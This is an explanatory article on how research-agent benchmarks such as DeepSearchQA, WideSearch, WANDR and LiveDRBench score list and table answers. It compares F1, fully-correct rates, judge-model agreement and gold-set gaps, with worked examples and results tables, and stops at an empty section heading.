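Some questions have a definite list as their answer, such as which countries had between one and two million people in 2023 according to the World Bank. Experts can't reasonably disagree about that list, though they may disagree about which papers belong in a survey. For questions like this, a benchmark can require the whole list and nothing else. The fully correct rate is the share of questions that a system answers this way. F1 also gives credit for incomplete lists, and the two scores can rank the same systems differently.

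### Four outcomes in DeepSearchQA

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, has 900 prompts from 17 fields. In one, the agent must use World Bank data from 2023 to list every country with a population between one and two million, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. Some prompts have a single answer, while others have a set of answers, which is either everything that meets a condition or the answers to several sub-questions. Each prompt refers to a fixed date or source so that the right answer doesn't change. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the gold answer, and the team then resolved differences and removed ambiguous prompts.

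A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether each item in a response means the same as a gold item. Each prompt gets its own precision, recall and F1, with items in place of claims. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all prompts, so a question with one answer has the same weight as a question with a long list. Each response also belongs to one of four classes:

- **Fully correct:** it has every gold item and nothing else.
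- **Correct with extraneous answers:** it has every gold item and at least one other item.
- **Partially correct:** it has some of the gold items but not all, with or without wrong ones.
- **Fully incorrect:** it has no gold items.

One question asks which universities were in the top 20 of a 2021 world ranking and also in the top ten of two related rankings. The answer is Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. OpenRouter, which sells access to many language models, describes one run on its *DeepSearchQA* page. The model listed only Harvard and Yale, so its precision was 1, its recall 2/5 and its F1 0.571, and the response was partially correct. If the model had listed all five and one wrong university, its F1 would have been 0.909. Neither response would have counted towards the fully correct rate.

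### Why the two scores disagree

Kaggle, Google's data science platform, ran ten systems on the benchmark. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the average F1 of the responses in the two middle classes, and the partially correct column is 100 minus the sum of the other three classes. Both columns are calculated from the published figures.

| System | Fully correct | Extraneous | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 | F1 of middle classes |
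|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro High | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 | 67 |
| GPT-5 High | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 | 66 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 66.5 | 62 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 40.4 | 7.8 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 60 |
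| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 | 5.9 | 22.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 16.8 | 64.3 | 27.9 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 71.0 | 22.2 | 58 |

GPT-5 High has a higher fully correct rate than Gemini 3 Pro Preview but a lower F1. A fully correct response adds 1 to the total and a fully incorrect one adds 0, so the average F1 is the fully correct rate plus whatever the middle classes contribute:

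$$\text{GPT-5 High: } 59.4 + 20.7 \times 0.669 = 73.2$$

$$\text{Gemini 3 Pro: } 56.6 + 30.7 \times 0.662 = 76.9$$

The two systems' partly correct answers are about equally good, but Gemini gives ten more of them per hundred questions, while GPT-5 High more often gets everything right or everything wrong. GPT-5 High would suit someone who needs a finished list, and Gemini would be more useful for a list that the user plans to check and extend.

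However, the evidence for GPT-5 High's advantage is weak. The two fully correct rates differ by only 2.9 points, and each has a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points. The difference in fully incorrect responses, 19.9% against 12.8%, is much clearer.

Gupta and colleagues call the roughly 15-point gap between the Gemini agent's F1 and its fully correct rate the "Last Mile Problem". They attribute it to agents that miss obscure items and agents that fail to stop when they should. But the size of the gap is a poor measure of either fault, because it also shrinks when a system finds no correct items. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the smallest gap in the table, 9.5 points, because 71% of its responses contain no correct item. The four response classes are more informative. The Gemini agent's response was not fully correct on about 34% of the questions. It found everything but added extra items on 10%,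 missed part of the answer on 14%, and found no correct items on 10%.

### Listing extra answers as a hedge

An agent that can't decide between two candidates can list both, which Gupta and colleagues call hedging. Their example is answering "Who won the 1994 World Cup?" with "Brazil and Italy". Brazil won, so the response has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, and the usual formula gives an F1 of 0.67. But they state that F1 on a single-answer question is always 1 or 0, and they treat a response with several candidates as a failure. A program that applies the formula to every prompt would therefore give this response a higher score than a program that follows the single-answer rule.

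The choice affects what an agent should do. Suppose it gives Brazil a 50% chance of being right and Italy a 40% chance:

| Response | Expected F1 by the formula | Expected score by the single-answer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brazil and Italy | 0.60 | 0 |

The formula rewards a likely guess here, as it does in longer answers, but under the single-answer rule a second candidate never pays.

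The rule doesn't cover every question with one correct item. In another of the paper's examples, the question is "Which US states border Maine?" and the response is "New Hampshire and Vermont". Only New Hampshire is correct. Gupta and colleagues list this as a set-answer question, so the response would get 0.67 for the same mistake that gets 0 in the World Cup example.

An extra item lowers F1 less when the list is long. A response that names the eight planets and adds Pluto has an F1 of 0.94. The fully correct rate does not reward hedging, but under it this response scores 0, the same as an empty one.

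A judge model also has to work out which names in a response are meant as answers. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, includes a sample question asking which of the heads of the four largest US banks had been in the job longest. The model's final answer was Jamie Dimon, but it also gave the other three executives' starting dates for comparison. The judge gave the response a precision of 1. Had it counted all four names as answers, precision would have been 1/4 and F1 0.40. Li advises showing the judge only the final answer, because the model's planning notes and search summaries cause it to score some responses too high and others too low.

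### F1 or accuracy in published scores

Anthropic reports F1 scores for DeepSearchQA, as Li explains, and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. The model under test can search the web, fetch whole pages and run code. OpenRouter reports the share of answers that are fully correct, which it calls accuracy. The models it tests see only the extracts on search results pages and can't run code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades their answers.

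So a score of 77% means different things on the two companies' pages. In Kaggle's results, each system's F1 was 9 to 22 points higher than its fully correct rate, which is a larger difference than the gaps between most neighbouring systems in the table.

OpenRouter's best result from August 2026 is 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with the Parallel search engine. This compares with 66.1% for the Gemini agent in the Kaggle table. Both figures are the percentage of answers that the same judge model graded as fully correct, but OpenRouter ran Claude Opus 5 on 745 of the 900 questions and gave it no access to full pages. The next table gives OpenRouter's results with Parallel for different search budgets, in percent.

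| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.8 | 58.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.0 | 51.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.5 | 49.5 | 63.0 |

The number of turns affects scores more than the choice of model does, and increasing it from one to 25 moves Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching the search engine from Parallel to Exa lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's share of fully correct answers from 73.6% to 69.0%, in runs of 25 turns on all 900 questions. Some of OpenRouter's other scores come from only 100 questions, where a result of 75% has a 95% margin of error of more than 8 percentage points.

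The software around the model can also lower a score. Li gives the example of a program that replaces the earlier conversation with a summary during long searches. If the summary leaves out the original question, the model often asks the user to repeat it and scores zero. Li considers setup a common reason why outside evaluations give lower scores than Anthropic's own, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between Claude Opus 4.5's 24.0% on Kaggle and Claude Opus 5's 77.0% on OpenRouter comes from a better model.

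### Cells, rows and tables in WideSearch

Another of Li's sample questions asks for the films that won the top prize at Cannes in three years, with the director of each. Each gold item pairs a film with its director, so a judge has to decide how to score an answer with the right film but the wrong director. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from ByteDance, handles this by requiring a table and scoring each cell separately.

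WideSearch has 100 tasks in English and 100 in Chinese. One asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. Its gold table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. The English tasks average about 940 cells and the Chinese tasks about 2,000. Few of the facts are hard to find, but each task requires many of them. People who did a sample of 100 tasks spent an average of 2.3 hours and consulted an average of 44 web pages per task.

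The evaluation has three steps:

1. A program checks that the response is a valid table with the required columns. If it isn't, the response scores zero.
2. The program matches the rows of the response to the gold rows by their key, which is one or more columns that identify a row. For the concerts, the key is the date. GPT-4.1 helps to match names that are worded differently.
3. The program compares the cells in each matched pair of rows. Some columns need an exact match, others have special rules for numbers, dates or links, and GPT-4.1 judges columns such as venues, where wording varies.

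Item-level F1 treats each cell as a claim. Row-level F1 treats each row as a claim and counts it as correct only if all its cells are correct. Table success, which Wong and colleagues call the success rate, requires a table with no wrong, missing or extra cells.

One question in the paper asks for the minimum grade average that master's programmes in civil engineering require at the eight Ivy League universities in the US and the Group of Eight in Australia. The gold table has 16 rows and four columns, for country, university, alliance and grade average. The next table compares five possible responses.

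| Response | Correct cells | Item F1 | Correct rows | Row F1 | Table success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every grade average is wrong | 48 of 64 | 0.750 | 0 of 16 | 0 | No |
| Four universities and all their details are wrong | 48 of 64 | 0.750 | 12 of 16 | 0.750 | No |
| Four universities are missing | 48 of 48 | 0.857 | 12 of 12 | 0.857 | No |
| One grade average is wrong | 63 of 64 | 0.984 | 15 of 16 | 0.938 | No |
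| Everything is right | 64 of 64 | 1 | 16 of 16 | 1 | Yes |

The response in the first row contains no correct grade averages, which are all the user wanted to know. Its item F1 is still 0.75 because the agent gets credit for the universities' names, countries and alliances. Row F1 is the better measure here. The second response also has 16 wrong cells, but they are confined to four rows, so the user gets 12 usable records and row F1 is 0.75.

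Row F1 can be too harsh in other cases. If the agent gets the date, tour, country and city of every concert right but every venue name wrong, the row F1 is 0, although the table would still be useful to someone who wants a list of tour dates.

Errors in the key lower the score more than other errors do, even in item F1. An agent that gives the wrong venue for a concert loses credit for one cell, but if it gives a date on which there was no concert, the program can't match the row and the agent loses credit for all five cells.

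OpenRouter's *WideSearch* page prints a real response that shows the arithmetic. The task was to list the abortion clinics within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, in 2024, with each clinic's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The gold table has six rows. The model found three of the clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one, so 14 of its 15 cells were correct and the gold table had 30:

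$$\text{Item } F_1 = \frac{2\times 14}{15+30} = 0.622 \qquad \text{Row } F_1 = \frac{2\times 2}{3+6} = 0.444$$

The item score matches the 62.2% that OpenRouter reports.

Other benchmarks use the same metric names but count different units. In *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same type, "Item-F1" counts only the keys of the rows. If the university is the key, a response with every grade average wrong would have an Item-F1 of 1 in Ko-WideSearch and 0.75 in the original WideSearch.

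### WideSearch results

The table gives scores in percent from the original paper and from OpenRouter's runs in August 2026. OpenRouter doesn't report row F1, and its results are for 25 turns with Perplexity's search engine. A "team" is a main agent that divides the task among several others.

| System | Item F1 | Row F1 | Table success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single agent (2025) | 57.9 | 31.7 | 2.3 |
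| o3, single agent (2025) | 52.6 | 34.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, team (2025) | 62.2 | 38.5 | 3.6 |
| o3, team (2025) | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1 |
| One person (2025) | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 84.0 | | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 83.4 | | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 77.1 | | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 68.2 | | 20.2 |

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 got more cells correct than o3, but o3 completed more tables. Among single agents, o3 also had the higher row F1, so its correct cells must have been concentrated in fewer rows.

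Item F1 and the share of completed tables diverge much more in the 2026 results. Claude Opus 5 is almost 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on item F1 but completed practically the same share of tables. The F1 gap comes from the tables that the models failed to complete, on which GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 80% and Claude Opus 5 about 60%. A few responses without a valid table could produce part of that gap, since each scores zero.

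These averages also show that errors are unevenly spread across tables. If each cell in a 1,000-cell table had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole table would be right only 37% of the time. At 84% per cell, a fully correct table would almost never occur. A model that averages 84% can get a fifth of the tables fully correct only if it misses large parts of others.

The newer models score about the same as a person working alone, even though they read only search extracts. The human figures come from ten people who did two tasks each. They could use any tools, including AI assistants, and had no time limit. The figures are imprecise because the sample is small: four of the 20 tables were complete, which is consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 42%. Most of OpenRouter's runs used 100 of the 200 tasks. On all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol with Parallel's search engine had an item F1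 of 80.6%, and 16.5% of its tables were complete.

Repeated attempts on WideSearch raise item F1 by more percentage points than table success. Wong and colleagues ran each system four times and also scored only the best response to each task. This raised the o3 team's item F1 from 57.3% to 68.9% and its table success from 5.1% to 9.5%. DeepSearchQA's lists are easier to complete with repeated attempts, and the Gemini agent's fully correct rate rose from 67.2% with one sample per question to 85.7% with eight. A user without the gold answer would still need a way to tell which sample is right.

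### Errors in the judge and the gold table

Table success is very sensitive to grading errors, because a single wrong verdict can turn a perfect table into a failure. Wong and colleagues had experts check the individual cells of 200 responses, and the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs 98.0% of the time when GPT-4.1 was the judge. That is accurate enough for item F1, but if 2% of the verdicts on a 1,000-cell table were wrong, 20 cells would be misgraded. The real effect is probably smaller, since the judge has little to decide in exact-match columns. However, the 98.0% figure may overstate the agreement, because the team had already revised every task on which automatic and human scores differed by too much.

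Other judge models reached between 97.8% and 98.3%, so the choice of judge should have little effect on item F1, though it could still change the number of complete tables. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its judge for WideSearch, so its results are not strictly comparable with those judged by GPT-4.1.

The gold table can also be wrong. If it omits a concert, an agent that finds the concert fails the task for including an extra row, while an agent that also misses it gets full marks. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues that exhaustive search tasks inherently have this problem, because checking that a list is complete requires the complete list, but a task is only worth setting if that list is hard to obtain. It warns that WideSearch may penalize responses that are better than its gold tables.

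### Checking records in WANDR

Perplexity's *WANDR*, a benchmark for collecting large numbers of records, addresses part of this problem by checking the sources that agents submit. One of its tasks is called "pharma_former_rd_heads", which suggests a search for former heads of research at drug companies, a group that nobody could be sure of listing completely.

An agent's output is a set of files. WANDR's verifier then works in four steps:

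1. It fetches the web pages that the agent submitted as evidence.
2. It normalizes the entities, so that different spellings of a name refer to the same person or company.
3. It removes duplicates.
4. A judge model assesses the records, using instructions and sometimes a hidden marking guide for that task.

WideSearch has a gold table that limits how many rows can count as correct. Removing duplicates matters more in a benchmark that gives credit for every record its source supports, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by listing one person under three spellings.

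This kind of evidence can show that a record is right even if nobody listed it beforehand, so an agent can get credit for finding an unexpected name. It can't show how many names are missing, so measuring recall would require a substitute for the total number of correct names, such as the K in F1@K.

The checks also depend on the services that carry them out. WANDR uses Perplexity's service to fetch pages and an OpenAI model as the judge, and it can test agents from six providers, including those two companies. If the verifier can't load a page, a correct record may lose its evidence. If the verifier fails to run, WANDR produces an error rather than a score of zero.

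## LiveDRBench's rule that a claim needs its evidence

Agents tested on WANDR must submit a source with each record. LiveDRBench, a Microsoft Research benchmark, also requires sources for some questions, but it compares them with a gold set instead of opening them. A claim that matches the gold set still scores zero if none of its supporting details match. Java and colleagues published the benchmark in August 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

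### Questions made by inversion

A common reading test gives a model a long document and asks for facts from it. Java and colleagues reverse this. They give the agent the facts and ask it to find what the facts describe, and often the document too. They call the method problem inversion, and it has four steps:

1. Take an existing problem that consists of a document, a question about it and a known answer.
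2. Turn the answer into a new question, which asks for the thing that has these properties.
3. Add properties until only one answer fits.
4. If other documents turn out to give the same answer, add them to the gold set.

The materials questions come from CURIE, a collection of questions about scientific papers. One CURIE task is to list every measured property of a material. LiveDRBench inverts this task by giving properties, such as a band gap of 3.35 electronvolts and crystal spacings of 0.325 and 0.521 nanometres, and asking for the material and the paper that reports them. These values match zinc oxide, a widely studied semiconductor, so a model may be able to name the material from memory. The paper is harder to identify because many papers report nearly the same values.

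The benchmark has 100 questions in eight categories:

| Category | Questions | Task | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFacts Geo | 19 | Find papers that use all the listed geographical datasets | Paper titles |
| SciFacts Materials | 17 | Identify a material from its properties | Material, with its source paper |
| NovelDS Identification | 6 | Find a dataset from a description | Paper title, with year, venue and link |
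| NovelDS Identification and Extraction | 11 | Find a dataset and report results from its paper | Findings, with details such as performance figures |
| NovelDS Peer Retrieval | 3 | Find comparable datasets | Datasets, with their attributes |
| PriorArt | 17 | Find papers that already contain the ideas in an abstract | Paper titles |
| Entities | 20 | List everything that meets several conditions | Names |
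| Flights | 7 | Identify a flight incident and explain what happened | Events or causes, with details such as sensor readings |

For PriorArt, Java and colleagues wrote abstracts that combine ideas from several machine learning papers. They used public discussions between authors and reviewers, where reviewers often point out related work that a paper didn't cite. An agent therefore can't answer by finding one paper and copying its references. An Entities question usually requires checking 80 to 140 candidates, and 8 to 30 of them belong in the answer.

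Every prompt includes an instruction to return a structured list with named fields. This avoids most of the problems FIRE-Bench has with splitting prose into claims. Gemini's agent still wrote reports, so the researchers extracted the fields from them by hand.

### Multiplying claims by sub-claims

Each claim in an answer can have sub-claims, and each of these can have sub-claims of its own. For an answer with $n$ claims and a gold set with $m$, the standard scores are:

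$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,s_i\,p_i \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i w_i\,s_i\,r_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the agreement between claim $i$ and its gold counterpart, usually 0 or 1. $p_i$ is the precision of the claim's sub-claims, which is their average agreement with the gold set, and $r_i$ is their recall. If the claim has no sub-claims, $p_i$ and $r_i$ are both 1. The optional weight $w_i$, which is 1 in the next example, can make some claims count for more.

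Suppose a question has five gold datasets, each with a year, a venue and a link as sub-claims. An agent lists four datasets:

| Dataset listed | Correct dataset? | Correct sub-claims | Standard score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 2 of 3 | 0.667 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | | 0 | 0 |

The standard scores add up to 1.667. Precision is 1.667/4 = 0.417, recall is 1.667/5 = 0.333, and F1 is 0.370. If only the datasets themselves counted, the agent would have three correct claims and an F1 of 0.667.

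The strict version replaces the averages with minimums. Dataset B then scores 0 because its link is wrong. A single claim that scores 0 makes precision 0, and a missing gold claim makes recall 0. If the agent had listed only dataset A, strict precision would be 1, but recall and F1 would still be 0. When agreement is always 0 or 1, a strict F1 of 1 requires an answer that is fully correct in DeepSearchQA's sense and has all its supporting details correct.

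Java and colleagues justify the strict version by arguing that users are unlikely to trust a correct claim if anything it was derived from is wrong. They suggest the strict version for questions that ask for a complete list, but their published results use the standard one.

The weights have a flaw in both versions. In the standard formula they appear only in the numerator, while the denominator simply counts claims, so the scores need not stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the gold set has two claims without sub-claims, one with a weight of 1.5 and one with a weight of 0.5. An answer that contains only the first has a precision of 1.5/1 and a recall of 1.5/2:

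$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1.5 \times 0.75}{1.5 + 0.75} = 1$$

The complete answer also has an F1 of 1, so leaving out half the gold set doesn't lower the agent's score. TREC's weighted nugget recall avoids this by dividing by the total weight. Doing the same here would give the incomplete answer a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.857. Precision would then also need a weight for wrong claims, which can't take one from a gold counterpart because they have none. The paper doesn't assign weights to any of the eight categories.

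### The judge's instructions

GPT-4o grades how well the claims and sub-claims agree with the gold set, using different instructions for different categories. For the two SciFacts categories, it compares a title or material name with the gold one and returns true only if the prediction contains "all the key information" in the gold answer. For PriorArt and Entities, it checks whether a title or name is in the gold list, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and common abbreviations.

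NovelDS and Flights need two steps because their answers have several fields. GPT-4o first finds the gold entry that corresponds to the agent's entry, using only the fields that identify it. It then compares the two entries and grades every field from 0 to 3:

- 3 if the value closely matches the gold value and keeps almost all the important information;
- 2 if it has the main idea but lacks key details or has minor inaccuracies;
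- 1 if there is some overlap but most of the essential meaning is missing;
- 0 if it is largely wrong or unrelated.

Numbers may differ by up to 1%. A link must be the same as the gold link or a shortened version of it. Text counts as equivalent if it has a similar meaning or if one value is a subset of the other. The instructions list "CNN" and "ResNet" as equivalent, though a ResNet is a kind of CNN (a type of neural network), so an agent may score just as well with the vaguer term. GPT-4o receives all the fields of an entry together, because Java and colleagues found that grading each field without its context can make the scores too low.

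A grade of 2 covers both omissions and small errors, and TREC's "partial support" label has the same problem. The paper also doesn't explain how it converts grades from 0 to 3 into agreement scores from 0 to 1. If it uses the obvious method, dividing by 3, a claim graded 2 whose sub-claims are all graded 2 would score 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.444. The agent would lose more than half the credit for that claim because of small imperfections at both levels.

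### Materials and their papers

The rule's effect is clearest in the materials questions, because each material has only one scored sub-claim, the title of the source paper. The agent is also prompted to give passages from the paper and its reasons, but these aren't scored. The table lists F1 scores for titles alone, for materials alone, and for both together.

| Agent | Paper title | Material | Both required | Share of material score kept |
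|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.735 | 0.504 | 0.314 | 62% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.348 | 0.320 | 0.150 | 47% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.170 | 0.305 | 0.022 | 7% |

Gemini's agent named materials almost as well as Perplexity's but rarely gave the right paper for them. Scoring only the material names would have shown little difference between the two agents.

The rule explains only part of the low score of OpenAI's agent. Treating F1 scores as shares of questions, which is only roughly accurate, suggests that the agent got both the material and the paper right on about five of the 17 questions, only the material on three, only the paper on seven, and neither on one or two. It lost credit for missing evidence on the roughly three questions where only the material was right. On the seven where only the paper was right, it had named the wrong material, or at least one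 that GPT-4o didn't accept, so it would have scored zero even without the rule.

In the two SciFacts categories, OpenAI's agent scored 0.721 on Geo, where it only had to find papers, and 0.314 on Materials. Its score for finding papers on the materials questions was 0.735, about the same as on Geo. So the materials questions seem harder for this agent because it also had to name the material.

The rule can also push scores so low that systems can't be told apart. Java and colleagues tested six ordinary language models with web search, and all six scored 0.000 on the materials questions. On Geo, the same models scored between 0.000 and 0.201.

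Few of the benchmark's other questions test evidence in this way. Geo and Entities have no scored sub-claims, and the PriorArt score counts only the matching papers, so 56 of the 100 questions effectively use ordinary precision and recall. The NovelDS and Flights questions multiply claim scores by sub-claim scores, but their sub-claims are mostly further details of the answer, such as a year or a sensor reading.

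### Answers from memory

Java and colleagues want to deny credit to a system that has merely memorized the answer, since it would probably fail on a new question. Tests in *LiveBrowseComp*, a benchmark from 2026, support this concern. One set of tests used BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions about facts that are hard to find. With all search tools removed, one model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Across six models and four benchmarks, this share ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%.

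Requiring a source would deny credit for some of those answers, but it can't show that the agent found the answer by searching. An agent could recognize zinc oxide from memory, then search for "zinc oxide band gap" and cite a matching paper, or it could remember the paper's title. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that agents often work in the first way. In more than half of their searches, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When the researchers removed the documents that supported the right answers, the models' average score fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% they scored without searching at all.

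*LiveBrowseComp* instead uses questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model answered fewer than 2% of these without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. New questions could protect LiveDRBench in a similar way. According to the *LiveDRBench* repository, Microsoft's team collected the data in May and June 2025, encrypted the answers to keep them out of training data, and planned regular updates. The existing questions offer less protection as newer models train on papers from that period.

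For the ICLR version, Java and colleagues also worked out the smallest set of searches needed to answer each question and measured how many of them the agents covered. OpenAI's agent covered 66.0%, Perplexity's 52.0% and Gemini's 46.8%. DeepResearcher, an open-source agent added for this version, covered 53.4%. The researchers conclude that agents don't search broadly enough, although four agents are too few to establish that. The ICLR abstract gives the same range of category F1 scores as the earlier version, 0.02 to 0.72, and the same overall F1 of 0.55 for OpenAI's agent.

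### When a correct answer scores zero

An agent that names the right material but cites the wrong paper gets the same score as one that names the wrong material. GPT-4o may accept a title with a spelling mistake, but an answer with a seriously garbled title gets no credit. A reader who only needs to know the material would disagree with that score, and could check the answer by looking up the material's properties.

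The penalty for an error also depends on how many sub-claims there are. The title is the only sub-claim on a materials question, so getting it wrong loses all the credit. A wrong link in NovelDS Identification loses a third, because the year and venue can still be right. The average weights all sub-claims equally, so a wrong year lowers the score as much as a link to the wrong dataset.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, has a more flexible rule called "gate-then-average". Its designers arrange the requirements for an answer in a tree and mark some as critical. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, gives the formula. If $K$ contains the critical requirements under a heading and $N$ the others, the score for that heading is:

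$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any requirement in } K \text{ scores below } 1 \\ \text{the mean score of } N & \text{if all of } K \text{ score } 1 \text{ and } N \text{ isn't empty} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the name of dataset B is critical and its year, venue and link are not, B scores 2/3, as it does under LiveDRBench's standard rule. If the link is critical too, B scores 0. If the link were correct but the year wrong, B would score 1/2, the average of its scores for year and venue. The designers can treat the source as essential and the year as a detail, but they have to decide which fields are critical for every question.

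In *CAP*, a judge opens the cited pages and checks whether they support the agent's claim. Any paper that reports the right values for zinc oxide could pass this check, whereas LiveDRBench accepts only papers in its gold set.

Multiplying answer scores by evidence scores is older than research agents. HotpotQA, a test from 2018, has a gold answer and gold supporting sentences for each question. *Revealing the Importance of Semantic Retrieval for Machine Reading at Scale* (2019) describes HotpotQA's joint score, which multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the supporting facts, does the same for recall, and calculates F1 from the two products. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of the test, points out that this joint F1 is not the product of the two F1 scores. The 2019 paper's system had an F1 of 58.8% for answers and 71.5% for supporting facts, which multiply to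 42.0%, but its joint F1 was 49.2%.

The same system got 46.5% of answers exactly right, 39.9% of the sets of supporting facts exactly right, and both right on 26.6% of questions. If the two were unrelated, both would be right only 18.6% of the time, so the system tended to have the right evidence when it had the right answer. OpenAI's agent shows no such tendency on the materials questions, where its two scores multiply to 0.370 and its combined score was 0.314, though with 17 questions that difference is only about one question. HotpotQA reports the separate scores as well as the joint one, and Java and colleagues do the same for materials, so readers who need only the answer can use the answer score.

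### Correct claims missing from the gold set

Java and colleagues tried to write questions with a single correct answer but expected to miss some valid answers. They therefore read all the claims from the agents they were testing and added the correct ones to the gold set before running the automatic grading.

Gemini's recall of 0.013 confirms that some of the 17 materials questions have more than one gold answer. If each had only one, even a single success would give a recall of about 0.059.

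Adding claims to the gold set corrects the scores of agents already tested but doesn't help agents tested later. Suppose the expanded gold set for a question has eight claims. An earlier agent returned six claims, all of them in the set. A later agent returns eight correct claims, six in the set and two new. The table gives the F1 of both agents before and after someone adds the two new claims.

| Agent | Gold set of 8 | Gold set of 10 |
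|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, 6 correct claims | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| Later agent, 8 correct claims | 0.750 | 0.889 |

With the larger gold set, both agents have a precision of 1, and the later one has higher recall (0.8 compared with 0.6). The later agent ranks lower until someone adds its new claims to the gold set. This problem should get worse as agents improve, because a stronger agent is more likely to find valid answers that the 2025 agents missed. TREC's definition questions had the same weakness, because the assessors wrote the nuggets after reading responses from the systems tested that year.

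*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that search a company's internal documents, corrects its gold set as it scores new systems. When a system retrieves documents outside the set, three judges classify them. If the answer requires a document, the benchmark adds it to the gold set and rewrites the gold answer to match. If a document is valid but not required, it stays out of the set, but retrieving it doesn't count as an error. If the same rule applied to claims, and the two new claims in the example were valid but not required, the later agent would have a precision of 6/6, a recall of 6/8 and an F1 of 0.857, the same as the earlier agent's.

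*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* compares two systems by pooling the documents they retrieved, correcting the gold set, and scoring both systems against the corrected set. This removes the advantage of having been tested first. Using this method for a public ranking would require keeping every system's answers and rescoring them all after each correction, so a system's published score could fall even if its answers hadn't changed.

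### GPT-4o's grades and the authors' own

To check the automatic grading, Java and colleagues also judged for themselves whether the claims agreed. Their judgments gave the same F1 scores as GPT-4o's in Geo, Materials and Entities. The table gives both scores for the other five categories.

| Category | OpenAI, GPT-4o | OpenAI, authors | Perplexity, GPT-4o | Perplexity, authors | Gemini, GPT-4o | Gemini, authors |
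|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelDS Identification | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| NovelDS Identification and Extraction | 0.470 | 0.462 | 0.333 | 0.358 | 0.345 | 0.319 |
| NovelDS Peer Retrieval | 0.585 | 0.609 | 0.311 | 0.322 | 0.338 | 0.334 |
| PriorArt | 0.539 | 0.552 | 0.419 | 0.430 | 0.082 | 0.133 |
| Flights | 0.540 | 0.523 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.261 | 0.252 |

Averaged over the eight categories, the two sets of grades differ by at most 0.006 for any agent, and Java and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can reliably grade new systems. But Gemini's averages agree partly because differences in individual categories cancel out. With the authors' grades, its PriorArt score was 0.133, more than 60% higher than the 0.082 it got with GPT-4o's grades, while its scores in the other four categories were slightly lower.

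GPT-4o gave all three agents lower PriorArt scores than the published ones, so it probably failed to recognize some titles in the gold list. Gemini's difference of 0.051, summed over 17 questions, is less than the full score for one question, so a few missed titles could have caused it.

Gemini's agent ranks slightly ahead of Perplexity's on NovelDS Identification and Extraction with GPT-4o's grades, but 0.039 behind with the authors' grades. That category has 11 questions, too few to tell which agent is better at the task. The check doesn't test the gold set either, because GPT-4o and the authors both graded against it. Microsoft lets users of its grading program replace GPT-4o with another OpenAI model, so scores from other groups may differ because of the judge.

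## Why LiveDRBench's two overall scores can disagree

Java and colleagues average LiveDRBench's eight category F1 scores in two ways. OpenAI's agent scores 0.555 by one method and 0.550 by the other, Perplexity's 0.355 and 0.331, and Gemini's 0.263 and 0.236. Both methods rank these three agents in the same order, but they rank some other models in the paper differently.

### Three averages

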